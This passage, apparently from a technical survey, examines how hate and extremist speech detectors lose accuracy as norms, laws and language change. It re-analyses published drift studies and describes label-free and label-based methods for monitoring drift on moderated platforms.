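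Some labels would change even without a new rule, because people applying the same rule disagree. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators used shared guidelines to label posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a safe set but disagreed on 163 posts that Bluesky had moderated and 120 near the line for moderation, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. A revised rule is also most likely to affect posts near the line. If 15% of labels change when people redo them under a new rule, and 10% change when people redo them under the old one, the new rule accounts for only about a third of the changes.

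*Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) asked annotators whether posts that already had hate speech labels violated a legal definition. Agreement among annotators was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62), and they could mark a post as unclear if they needed more context to judge it. Relabelling posts this way measures the difference between two definitions. To measure how norms change, researchers would have to ask similar people the same question about the same posts years apart, which none of these projects did.

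### Norms that change without an announcement

What counts as extreme can change without anyone recording it, as when people reclaim a slur. "Queer" was long an insult, and many people now use it to describe themselves. If labellers once marked every post containing the word as abusive, those labels are now wrong for posts in which people describe themselves but still right for posts that use it to insult someone. A developer cannot fix this by removing the word from a list, because someone has to reread the posts to tell the two uses apart.

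Both versions of Meta's policy allow people to use a slur about themselves if their intention is clear. Meta nevertheless removed a drag artist's video because it wrongly found that a term in it broke the ban on slurs, according to *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. This was an ordinary error, because the rule already permitted the video. A detector trained on labels from before a term was reclaimed would make the same error for a different reason, but the removal would look identical.

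Norms can also become stricter. The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" for the spread of ideas such as bullying, trauma and prejudice to new and milder kinds of behaviour, and Ekaterina Vylomova and Haslam have looked for this widening in how people use the words. Where it has happened, some "acceptable" labels are out of date, and an old detector misses posts that people now consider abusive. After Meta's revision, by contrast, an old detector would flag too many posts. Franzese and colleagues cite research in which models trained on text from long historical periods handled changing norms poorly.

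### New laws and new lists

A government can change which label is correct even if the platform doesn't edit its policy. Sharma (2025) argues in *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards place marginalised groups* that Meta's revision breaches the company's duties under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023. No court had ruled on that when Sharma wrote, a week after the revision. If Sharma is right, a label can be out of date for a detector that enforces Meta's policy and still correct for one that checks compliance with British law. Under Meta's policy, users in the European Union can request the removal of posts that break their country's hate speech laws.

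Changes to lists of banned organisations can also change a detector's labels. In February 2025 the United States designated eight Latin American cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. If a detector's labels follow that list, the label for a post praising one of the cartels changed from "criminal" to "terrorist" on the day of the designation.

### Cases without a category

The cartels fit neither the terrorist nor the criminal label well. *Neither Terrorist nor Criminal* (2026), Rebecca Fainberg's article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), compares them with Meta's definitions. A terrorist organisation must use violence for a political, religious or ideological aim, whereas cartels mainly want money. A criminal organisation needs three or more people who share a name, colours, a gesture or a symbol and commit crimes such as murder or drug trafficking.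 Meta puts both kinds in its strictest tier, but Fainberg argues that the separate definitions lead to different enforcement in practice, and that groups can exploit the gap. A platform can also learn from a government's list which organisations to watch, but not what their posts look like.

Violent subcultures can fall outside both definitions. GNET published a report in February 2026 on how platforms respond to online subcultures of "nihilistic violence". A loose network of teenagers who celebrate school shooters would not be terrorists under Meta's definition if they had no cause, and would not be a criminal organisation if they had no shared name or symbol. Labellers who can choose only "terrorist", "criminal" or "acceptable" will disagree about how to label the network's videos, and this will look like carelessness even though the labelling scheme is at fault.

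Adding a fourth category later leaves the old labels out of date, because the original labellers were not asked about it and any post they marked "acceptable" might belong in it. Lu and colleagues' system allows the set of labels to change and refers a post to a person if it does not closely resemble any earlier case. Fainberg recommends that platforms rely less on lists of organisations and more on behaviour and the harm it does. Meta moved in that direction in March 2026, when it announced that it would remove content about QAnon (a conspiracy movement) and Antifa (a label for militant anti-fascists) if signs of a threat accompany it.

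### Whose rule should a detector follow?

A platform's own policy is the easiest standard to apply, but the company can rewrite it when the political climate changes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, accused Meta of rewriting its policy to appease the incoming US administration. Laws are harder to change, but they differ between countries and permit a lot of abusive language. People in a targeted group are often the first to know what a coded term means, though they do not all agree on what counts as extreme. Expert definitions can stay the same across platforms, but someone has to choose the experts.

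People who agree on a standard can still disagree on a label. The Oversight Board judges cases by international human rights law. A majority of its members let Meta keep two videos that misgendered identifiable transgender people, while a minority held that the same law required their removal.

Supporters of stricter detection argue that platforms fail to recognise hate they already ban. CyberWell, an Israeli nonprofit that monitors antisemitism and works with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, made this argument in an October 2026 comment to the Oversight Board on moderation by language models. Its examples include an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a juice-box emoji standing for Jews, and an Arabic post whose author put dots between the letters to get past the software. CyberWell wants examples and tests supplied by specialists, better coverage of dialects and irony,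 and human review of difficult posts. Supporters can cite an ADL finding, reported by The Jerusalem Post, that Instagram failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content ADL researchers had flagged to it. That figure depends on the ADL's judgement of what was hateful.

York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, set out EFF's case against relying on such systems, arguing that software misjudges culture and context and that the people it silences often belong to the groups it should protect. Removals can also destroy evidence of serious crimes. According to leaked Meta documents cited in a second EFF article, algorithms for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since Meta is very unlikely to have deleted most harmless Arabic posts. The leak is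 several years old, but EFF says that researchers in the region still see excessive removal.

CyberWell replies that models that take context into account can avoid the mistakes of slur lists, and that people should decide doubtful cases. York and McSherry accept that models may become more precise and that automation spares moderators from viewing horrific material, but they consider the gain in precision unproven. Good's testimony, which comes from CyberWell's own field, gives their worry some support, because Jewish users had told Good that Meta's systems removed their posts when they spoke out against antisemitism.

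EFF joined other groups in demanding that Meta reverse its January 2025 revision, and is not asking for looser rules. Both EFF and CyberWell also want human review and more openness about how the systems perform. They disagree about what to do while error rates remain uncertain. CyberWell wants platforms to extend detection to more languages, formats and features. EFF would allow automated removal only where confidence in its accuracy is high, and opposes laws that effectively require automated removal.

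Groups that apply different standards may not agree on what counts as an error. CyberWell uses the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, which critics say can cover political criticism of Israel. If a platform stored a separate label for each standard, it could see which of a detector's apparent mistakes are disagreements between the standards, but it would still have to choose which standard decides whether a post stays up.

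## How much performance is lost over time, and why

Since 2020, researchers have measured how much worse detectors do on posts newer than their training data. Several of the best-known figures overstate the loss caused by old training data, because they partly reflect differences between the test posts.

### Why random splits flatter a detector

Developers test a detector on labelled posts kept out of its training data. A random split takes the test posts from the same period as the training posts, while a time-ordered split uses only later posts. A detector in use classifies only later posts, so a random split is a poor guide to how well it will perform.

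A random split is an easier test than a time-ordered one because posts come in clusters. Suppose 200 people insult the same contestant during one week of a television show. A random split that sets aside 15% of posts for testing puts about 170 of these insults in the training data and 30 in the test set, and the detector can get the 30 right by recognising the contestant's name. If a time-ordered split puts all 200 in the test set, the name is new to the detector. Posts by one prolific author, replies in one thread and near-copies of one message make a random split easier in the same way.

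A lower score on a time-ordered split shows that the later posts resemble the training posts less. The reason may be that people's language has changed, or that the later posts come from different authors, concern a different event, or were collected through a different search.

### The Italian study that later papers cite

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) describe *Time of Your Hate* as the first study of how hate speech detection declines over time. They worked with Contro l'odio ("against hate"), a project that monitored Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. They trained two detectors on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each. The detectors were AlBERTo, a version of BERT pretrained on Italian tweets, and a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier.

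| | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of the test tweets | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| AlBERTo: precision | 0.600 | 0.218 |
| AlBERTo: recall | 0.535 | 0.707 |
| AlBERTo: F1 for hateful tweets | 0.557 | 0.330 |
| AlBERTo: macro F1 | 0.680 | 0.587 |
| SVM: F1 for hateful tweets | 0.540 | 0.256 |
| SVM: macro F1 | 0.640 | 0.517 |

The size of the loss depends on the metric. Justen and colleagues quote drops of 0.227 and 0.284 in F1 for hateful tweets, and say that such a drop would severely limit a detector's usefulness. Macro F1 fell by less than half as much, by 0.093 and 0.123. In November 2026, Franzese and colleagues still cited the study as evidence of sharp drops.

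The fall in F1 may simply reflect the smaller share of hateful tweets in February, shown in the first row of the table. In September, AlBERTo caught 54% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 17% of the acceptable ones. If both rates had stayed the same, the smaller share of hateful tweets alone would have cut its F1 to about 0.32. The reported figure is 0.33. For the SVM, the same calculation gives 0.25, and the reported figure is 0.26. Florio and colleagues attribute the fall in precision to more varied language. But recall rose, reaching 71% for AlBERTo in February, which is odd if the detectors were failing to keep pace with new ways of expressing hate.

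Class-mix drift could therefore account for the whole decline. AlBERTo's false positive rate rose to about 24%, but its recall rose too, much as both would with a lower threshold. The fall in precision was still a problem for users, since nearly four in five of the detector's flags in February were wrong, but training it on new vocabulary would not necessarily have helped.

It is unclear why the hateful share fell so far. The same annotators labelled every month's tweets, but Florio and colleagues suspect that the labels were inconsistent because the examples in the guidelines came from earlier years and fit the 2019 tweets poorly. If so, some of the false alarms were hateful tweets that the annotators had missed.

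Another of the study's experiments gives better evidence that old training data hurt performance. Florio and colleagues also trained AlBERTo on about 10,000 tweets from the five months before February and tested it on the same February tweets. It reached a macro F1 of 0.679, against 0.587 for the version trained on old tweets. The makeup of the test set cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both versions. The newer version flagged only about 9% of the acceptable tweets, but it also caught only 54% of the hateful ones, so part of its advantage may come from a stricter threshold. Its training tweets also resembled the test tweets in format, since both were complete, whereas Twitter's older interface had cut the 2015–2017 tweets off at 140 characters.

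### German newspaper comments

In their main experiment, Justen and colleagues compared two classifiers using 256,173 comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. They trained one only on comments posted before the last eight months of that period, and a control on an equal number of comments drawn from the whole period. They tested both on comments from the last eight months that neither had been trained on. The control had an overall F1 of 0.632, and the classifier with older training data had 0.590.

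The gap between the two classifiers grew unevenly, from 0.038 in November 2019 to 0.099 in June 2020. It shrank to 0.010 in January and peaked at 0.117 in March, when the pandemic brought many new words into the comments. "Corona" alone appeared 3,019 times in March and April. Only about a third of the control classifier's training comments came from the test period, so a fully up-to-date classifier might have had a larger lead.

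The control's F1 also fell over the eight months, from 0.693 to 0.572. That drop of 0.121 is about two-thirds of the other classifier's drop of 0.182, even though the control's training data included comments from the test period. Justen and colleagues suggest that the older comments in that training data lowered the control's scores, which may partly explain the decline.

A change in the mix of accepted and rejected comments may explain another part of the loss. For June, the classifier with older data has a published F1 of 0.473, although its precision and recall are both about 0.60. This is possible only if the figures are averages over the two classes. The control's average recall fell only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.666. If that average weighted both classes equally, a change in the mix could have lowered F1 without affecting average recall. Justen and colleagues balanced the classes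 over the whole dataset but not within each month, so the mix could vary from month to month.

In a second experiment, they divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on all the others. F1 dropped by up to 0.31 when the test block was later than the training block, and by little or nothing when it was earlier. Their explanation is that comments from 2020 still mention news stories from 2019, whereas no comment from 2019 mentions the lockdown. The difference would also arise if the last block, which covers the start of the pandemic, were harder for every classifier. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found the same asymmetry in language models' predictions of ordinary text. Models trained on earlier years did worse on later text than models trained on later years did on earlier text. This makes the first explanation more plausible,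 though the result does not concern hate speech.

### Five datasets and one cooking show

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared random and time-ordered splits on five datasets. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in training and test sets, so class-mix drift cannot explain their results. The table gives macro F1 for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the English datasets and for BERT on the others.

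| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Time-ordered split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (English) | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Sanguinetti (Italian) | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Pereira (Spanish) | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Jiang (Chinese) | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| Founta (English) | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that longer periods generally bring larger drops. However, the Chinese dataset covers by far the longest period and shows almost no drop. Its creators searched Weibo for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and its later posts do not revolve around any particular event. The Italian result is less certain than it looks, because the test set contained only 506 tweets. Jin and colleagues had to download the Italian dataset's tweets again, and after they removed duplicates, only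 3,962 of the original 6,928 were left.

The largest drop is mainly due to tweets about an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*. Waseem and Hovy had used the show as a search term, and most of the abusive tweets in the later test set were about its contestants. The name "Kat" had a correlation of 0.55 with abuse in that set, while no word in the earlier training tweets had a correlation above 0.17. A RoBERTa model already trained on 11 other hate speech datasets caught 84% of the abusive tweets in the random split and 40% in the time-ordered one, although a slightly higher share of the tweets it flagged in the time-ordered split were abusive.

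Some of the tweets the classifier missed are doubtful examples of abuse. One calls Kat, a contestant on a TV show, horrible and wishes that she and her partner would "get eliminated already". The annotators knew the show and counted the tweet as sexist, but a reader who did not know who Kat was would see only a viewer complaining about a contestant.

Jin and colleagues then deleted words connected with particular topics and retrained the model. The gap between the two splits shrank from 12.9 to 9.7 points. The random-split score fell more, from 87.6 to 81.8, while the time-ordered score fell from 74.7 to 72.1. Part of the original gap therefore arose because the random split let the model benefit from learning the contestants' names.

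Jin and colleagues also asked OpenAssistant, a 30-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained on the dataset, to judge the same tweets from a short instruction. The split could not affect what it had learned, so it should have scored about the same on the random and later test sets if they were equally difficult. It did on Founta's tweets, but on Waseem and Hovy's its macro F1 was 7.2 points higher on the later set. Jin and colleagues think the abuse in that set was more open, as 8.4% of its tweets contained a swear word, compared with 5.6% in the random set. Since the later tweets were easier for a general-purpose model, the 16.9-point drop may understate how much the unfamiliar topic hurt the trained models' performance.

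One account also wrote nearly all the racist tweets, so a random split puts its tweets in both the training and test sets. Jin and colleagues did not measure how much this raised the random-split score. The drop they found is a real failure on later posts, but it reflects how a collection's topics and authors were spread over time more than how fast abusive language changes.

### Does *Hatevolution* show a decline?

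*Hatevolution* (2025), the source of the sentence pairs with new words discussed earlier, also tested its 20 models on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, collected for research on online attacks in Singapore. Di Bonaventura and colleagues scored the models separately for each year. On later posts, most models were worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers conclude that language models are not robust to changes in hate speech.

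A rising score for one class and a falling score for the other is also what a change in the class mix would produce. The paper's main table of scores does not list the class shares, but one weak model reveals them. FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of zero for hateful posts every year, because it labelled everything non-hateful. Its recall for non-hateful posts was therefore 1 and its precision equalled their share, s, which gives:

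F1 = 2s / (1 + s), so s = F1 / (2 − F1)

Its score for non-hateful posts was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022. These figures imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%.

The table compares GPT-4o's actual F1 with the F1 it would have had if, in every year, it had caught 84% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 36% of harmless ones. The last column gives its recall, calculated from its published scores for the two classes and the share of posts in each class.

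| Year | Hateful share | F1 with constant error rates | GPT-4o's reported F1 | GPT-4o's implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 88% |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 87% |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 81% |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 81% |

GPT-4o's recall, the share of hateful posts it caught, was about the same in 2022 as in 2017. Its false positive rate was about 31% in 2017 and between 34% and 37% in later years. Perspective's recall, calculated in the same way, was 35% in 2017 and 34% in 2022. These figures are approximate. Di Bonaventura and colleagues left out answers that did not follow the instructions, so the models' scores may cover slightly different posts. The data for 2017 probably included few posts, since the team excluded earlier years for lack of data. Still, a steady loss of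 ability would have lowered recall, and neither model shows any sign of that.

The posts could not have shown much ageing in any case. GPT-4o was judging posts written before its training data ended in October 2023, and the paper lists cut-offs of 2021 or later for the other models.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also asked whether models that do well on standard, undated test sets do well on their two time-sensitive tests. They compared the models' rankings on four standard sets with their rankings on the time-sensitive tests, using rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlations ran from −0.28 to −0.15 for the yearly Reddit scores and from −0.31 to 0.19 for the sentence pairs. The researchers take this as evidence that standard tests are unreliable guides. But with so few models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, and one reaches 0.53.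 The rankings on the standard sets also correlated only modestly with one another, at 0.36 on average. The results are too imprecise to show whether a high rank on a standard test predicts good performance on newer language.

Vidgen and colleagues' models became much more accurate on HateCheck over four rounds of adversarial data collection, in which annotators devised difficult examples, but this improvement did not carry over to the ordinary dated Reddit posts. On those posts, the first-round model averaged a macro F1 of 0.60, against 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59 for the models from later rounds.

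### Tests from 2026

Newer studies include stronger models, and their results also depend on how difficult the test posts are. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 1,000 Persian tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022. A LLaMA-3 detector trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had a macro F1 of 88.4 on the 2022 tweets and 57.9 on the 2013 tweets. Bokaei and colleagues say this difference can reflect the distance in time between training and test tweets.

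Other results from Bokaei and colleagues make that doubtful. GPT-5, which was not trained on Persian hate speech datasets in this experiment, scored 90.6 on the 2022 tweets, 50.6 on those from 2015 and 59.9 on those from 2013. Another LLaMA-3 detector, trained on tweets from all ten years, still scored only 64.0 on 2013, compared with 90.3 on 2022. The early tweets were hard for every model, and Bokaei and colleagues found that the vocabulary in those tweets was more varied. Judging by the published figures, the hateful share of the yearly samples also rose from about 18% to a peak of about 48%.

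Comparing the trained detector with GPT-5 year by year helps account for some years' tweets being harder to classify. If distance in time from the training data were the main problem, the detector's lead should be largest in the training years, 2020–2022. Its lead averaged 6 points in those years and 7 points in 2013–2019. This check is rough because each yearly test set contained only about 200 tweets and the lead ranged from −2 to 21 points. GPT-5 may also know recent Persian better than older Persian, which would hide some of the effect of time.

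*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found little loss over time in English comments. Xin and colleagues trained a small detector on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, and tested it on comments from 2017. They set the threshold to reach a recall of at least 85% on the earlier comments, and recall on the later ones was 84.5%. Missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments. Moving to a different kind of material reduced recall far more than moving forward in time on the same sites. In the same study, a detector trained on Jigsaw's comments had a recall of only 71% on posts that Vidgen's annotators had written to fool a detector.

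*PersonaHate* (2026) tested models on six topics that emerged around the start of the 2020s, including masks, vaccines, the storming of the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, had an overall F1 of 68.3% without special training, but its best and worst topics were 37.6 points apart. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61.0%, with a gap of 17.2 points. The test has only 540 posts, or about 90 per topic, so individual topic scores are imprecise. The results show that a model can be much weaker on one topic than its average suggests. They do not measure decline over time, because the test has no matching set of older topics and Qwen3 came out years after these events.

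GPT-5 also classified tweets written well before its release. None of these experiments tests a language model on hateful posts written after its training data end, which are the posts a platform would need it to classify. More capable models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Qwen3, and these scores are weak evidence of how well the newer models would handle slurs that appear next year.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

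Justen and colleagues' control points to the right design. Let S(a, b) be the score of a detector trained on posts from period a and tested on other posts from period b. The decline that people usually quote is S(old, old) − S(old, new). It has two parts:

S(old, old) − S(old, new) = [S(old, old) − S(new, new)] + [S(new, new) − S(old, new)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the new posts are for a detector with up-to-date training. The second measures the loss from old training data, because it compares two detectors on the same posts. In an invented example, a detector trained in 2023 has an AUC of 0.90 on posts from 2023 and 0.80 on posts from 2026. If a detector trained on 2026 posts reaches only 0.84 on the 2026 test, 0.06 of the 0.10 decline comes from harder posts and 0.04 from old training data.

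*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) used a version of this comparison for social media posts. It trained one set of models only on posts from before the test period and another on the same number of posts, some of them from the test period. *Drift Happens* (2026) arranges the scores in a grid, with a row for each training cut-off and a column for each test period, so each column shows how detectors of different ages perform on the same posts.

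Testing classifiers with a single cut-off date can mislead. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), a study of classifiers for malicious Android apps, calls this "temporal luck". On average, DREBIN scored 0.72 and DEEPDREBIN 0.70, but DEEPDREBIN's results varied by about 0.10 from one split to another. A test with only one cut-off date could easily have made the worse method look better. Similarly, a cut-off just before March 2020 would make almost any detector of abusive comments appear to lose performance quickly.

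For extreme speech, the grid needs further controls:

1. **Sampling.** Researchers collect posts from one platform in the same way every quarter, without search terms tied to events, and save them before moderators can delete any. Extreme posts are rare, so a random sample needs a supplement. Bokaei and colleagues picked half of each year's tweets at random and the other half evenly across a classifier's range of scores. That method is consistent over time, though it can under-represent forms of hate that the classifier does not recognise.
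2. **Labels.** One team labels all the posts in shuffled order, with the dates hidden, under one written rule. This prevents a change in the rule or in the annotators' habits from looking like a decline. Annotators also need notes on coded terms from each period, or they will miss meanings that have since faded.
3. **Class mix.** Every training set has the same size and the same share of extreme posts. The researchers report recall, false positive rate and AUC, and calculate precision and F1 for one fixed class mix.
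4. **Authors.** No author appears in both training and test data, and neither do copies of a post or replies from the same thread.
5. **Topics.** The researchers score familiar topics and new ones separately. If recall falls only on new topics, the detector has met an unfamiliar event, and people may be expressing hostility much as they did before.

Each test period also needs enough extreme posts. With 400, a recall of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. That is enough to detect a loss as large as the one on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, but not one as small as Xin and colleagues found.

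Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by applying the word swaps from *Hatevolution* to slurs, replacing a recent coded term with an older one that means the same. If the detector catches the old version and misses the new one, the new word caused the miss. Editing harmless posts that use the coded term in its ordinary sense would show how many false alarms the detector raises once it has learned the term as an insult.

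## How drift is monitored when few posts are labelled

A site that uses a detector daily has far fewer labels than a controlled experiment needs, because its moderators label only the posts that the detector flags or users report. In the running example, the site learns the correct labels of the 1,790 flagged posts, but the 200 extreme posts that the detector missed are among the other 98,210, which are unlabelled. To monitor drift, the site has to either make an assumption in place of the missing labels or have people label more posts.

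### Comparing recent posts with older ones

The cheapest monitors use no labels. They compare a reference window, such as the month in which the developer tested the detector, with the latest posts, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a set amount. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance between word frequencies. If P and Q are a word's frequencies in the two windows and M is their average, then

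JS distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

where the sums run over all words. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the windows have no words in common.

Rare words hardly affect the distance. In the example, a third of extreme posts adopt a code word. Suppose that posts average 20 words and that each of these posts swaps one slur for the code word. If nothing else changes, the distance rises from 0 to at most 0.013. Chance alone would normally produce a larger distance between two samples of unchanged language.

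Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents whole posts. It uses a similarity function κ, which is close to 1 for posts with nearly the same embedding and close to 0 for unrelated ones:

MMD² = mean κ(old, old) + mean κ(new, new) − 2 × mean κ(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old posts resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the MMD is about zero. To check whether a positive result could be due to chance, the developer shuffles the posts between the windows many times and recalculates the MMD each time. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) applies MMD to text alongside the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Many such tests were developed for low-dimensional data such as sensor readings,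 and *DetAIL* (2022) cites experiments by Feldhans and colleagues that found a need for versions designed for text. Embeddings have the advantage of changing little when posts are harmlessly reworded. But insults that use "MTN" and read like talk about phones may have nearly the same embeddings as posts by MTN customers.

A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old posts from new ones. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* gives the theoretical basis for this by showing that drift is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and time. If the classifier can date posts it was not trained on more accurately than guessing would, their text has drifted. In the running example, the code word would raise the classifier's accuracy to 50.2% at most. On a test of 100,000 posts, guessing alone often gives an accuracy between 49.7% and 50.3%, so this increase would not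 trigger an alarm.

A classifier trained to tell new posts from old ones may be more useful for its ranking of posts than for its accuracy. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that the examples such a classifier most confidently assigned to the new period helped to show what had changed. On a moderated site, these might include new coded insults, but also many posts about an election or a new phone.

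All three methods raise alarms about harmless changes. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes monitors that don't use labels as generally prone to false alarms. Such monitors also cannot detect a change in the rule if the posts stay the same. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that they rely on p(x) and p(y|x) often changing together. When the site in the example decided to allow 300 of its extreme posts, no text changed, so the distances between texts could not change.

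### Monitoring scores and uncertainty

A site can also monitor the detector's scores, which it already has for every post. Rabanser and colleagues compared methods on image collections altered in various ways. With 10,000 images, tests on an image classifier's own scores detected 79% of the changes, and an old-versus-new classifier detected 67%. When the researchers altered only 10% of the images, the score-based tests detected the change 66% of the time with 10,000 images and 25% with 100. The code word in the running example appears in 0.3% of posts, a much smaller share than the 10% of images altered in that test.

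Some of the changes Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. For example, sixes slant differently in the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, but this made little difference to the classifier's accuracy. They suggest labelling the examples that look most typical of the new period and checking the classifier's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than a general audit, but on a site where most new-looking posts are about the news, it would mostly measure how well the detector handles news.

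Uncertainty is another signal. The usual measure for a score p is entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A score of 0.5 has an entropy of 1, and a score of 0.03 has an entropy of 0.19, so average entropy rises when more posts get scores near 0.5. In the "MTN" example, the 25 insults with middling scores would raise it slightly, but the 60 insults that the model scored 0.03 would not, because their entropy is as low as that of customers' posts.

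Disagreement between models can reveal some of these confident errors. If several models agreed on old posts but disagree on a new one, at least one of them must be wrong about it. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that researchers often use disagreement to monitor how well models generalise. But models trained on the same old posts may all miss a new slur, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

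Some methods estimate a detector's accuracy without new labels. Importance weighting, for example, gives more weight to old labelled posts that resemble current ones, then measures accuracy on the reweighted set. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that performance estimates of this kind commonly assume p(y|x) has not changed. A sense shift breaks that assumption. Reweighting also cannot account for a newly coined word, because no old post contains it.

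### Estimating the share of extreme posts

The flag rate alone can give an estimate of how much extreme speech a site has. Flags come from extreme posts that the detector catches and acceptable posts that it wrongly flags, so

flag rate = recall × extreme share + false positive rate × (1 − extreme share)

and therefore

extreme share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

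*Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) calls this method adjusted classify and count, and says it gives good estimates when only the class shares change. The table applies it to the running example, using the 80% recall and 1% false positive rate that the developer measured at the start.

| | Posts flagged | True extreme share | Estimated extreme share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,790 | 1% | 1% |
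| Half as many extreme posts | 1,395 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| New term | 1,590 | 1% | 0.75% |
| More permissive rule | 1,790 | 0.7% | 1% |
| News of a terrorist attack | 1,970 | 1% | 1.23% |

The new term cuts recall to 60%, and the flag rate falls from 1.79% to 1.59%. The formula still uses a recall of 80%, so the site would conclude that hate had fallen by a quarter when people had only changed their words. After the attack, the extra false alarms look like a rise in hate. Both errors come from using an old recall or false positive rate, which a site cannot detect from the flag rate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* tested many estimators more elaborate than this formula and found the same pattern. Many coped with a changed class mix but not with other kinds of drift, and all had trouble when p(y|x) changed.

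A few newly labelled posts can correct the estimated share of extreme posts. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) proposes labelling a small sample and using it to estimate how likely a post with each score is to break the rules. If low-scoring posts are extreme more often than before, the estimated share goes up. The sample has to include enough low-scoring posts to show this change, so labelling only flagged posts would miss it.

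### Alarms that count errors

If correct labels keep arriving, a site can monitor the detector's mistakes directly. The best-known alarm of this kind is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). After each labelled post, DDM updates the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i), where i is the number of posts. It remembers the values at which pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and declares drift when

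pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

DDM sets a lower warning level by using a multiplier of 2 instead of 3. If the error rate then reaches the drift level, DDM trains a new model on the posts since the warning. If the error rate falls back, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

DDM performed well on a set of electricity prices, where the correct answer arrives soon after each prediction, and on most of its artificial test data. Those tests were easy because half of the examples belonged to each class and, in most of the datasets, the change swapped the correct labels. In content moderation, the changes are much smaller. The detector in the running example misclassifies 1.19% of posts, and the new term raises that to 1.39%. If DDM had processed 100,000 labelled posts before the change, it would need roughly 60,000 more to declare drift.

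The overall error rate has the same flaw as plain accuracy when one class is rare. Raising the threshold in the first example cut recall from 80% to 60% but halved total errors, so DDM would not have raised an alarm. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (2015) makes a similar criticism and proposes separately monitoring recall, precision and their equivalents for the other class.

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, a method that doesn't require users to choose how far back to look. It keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its average differs from that of the newer part by more than chance would explain. They proved limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms and misses changes. These guarantees apply to whatever number it monitors, but a site whose labels come only from flagged posts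 can use it to monitor precision, not recall.

### What a random audit costs

Moderators who label only flagged posts cannot tell whether people have adopted a new term or are posting less hate. With the new term, moderators find 600 correct flags and 990 false alarms. If people had written 750 extreme posts in familiar language, moderators would also find 600 correct flags, with 992 or 993 false alarms. The two cases differ mainly in the unflagged posts, which contain 400 missed extreme posts in the first case and 150 in the second.

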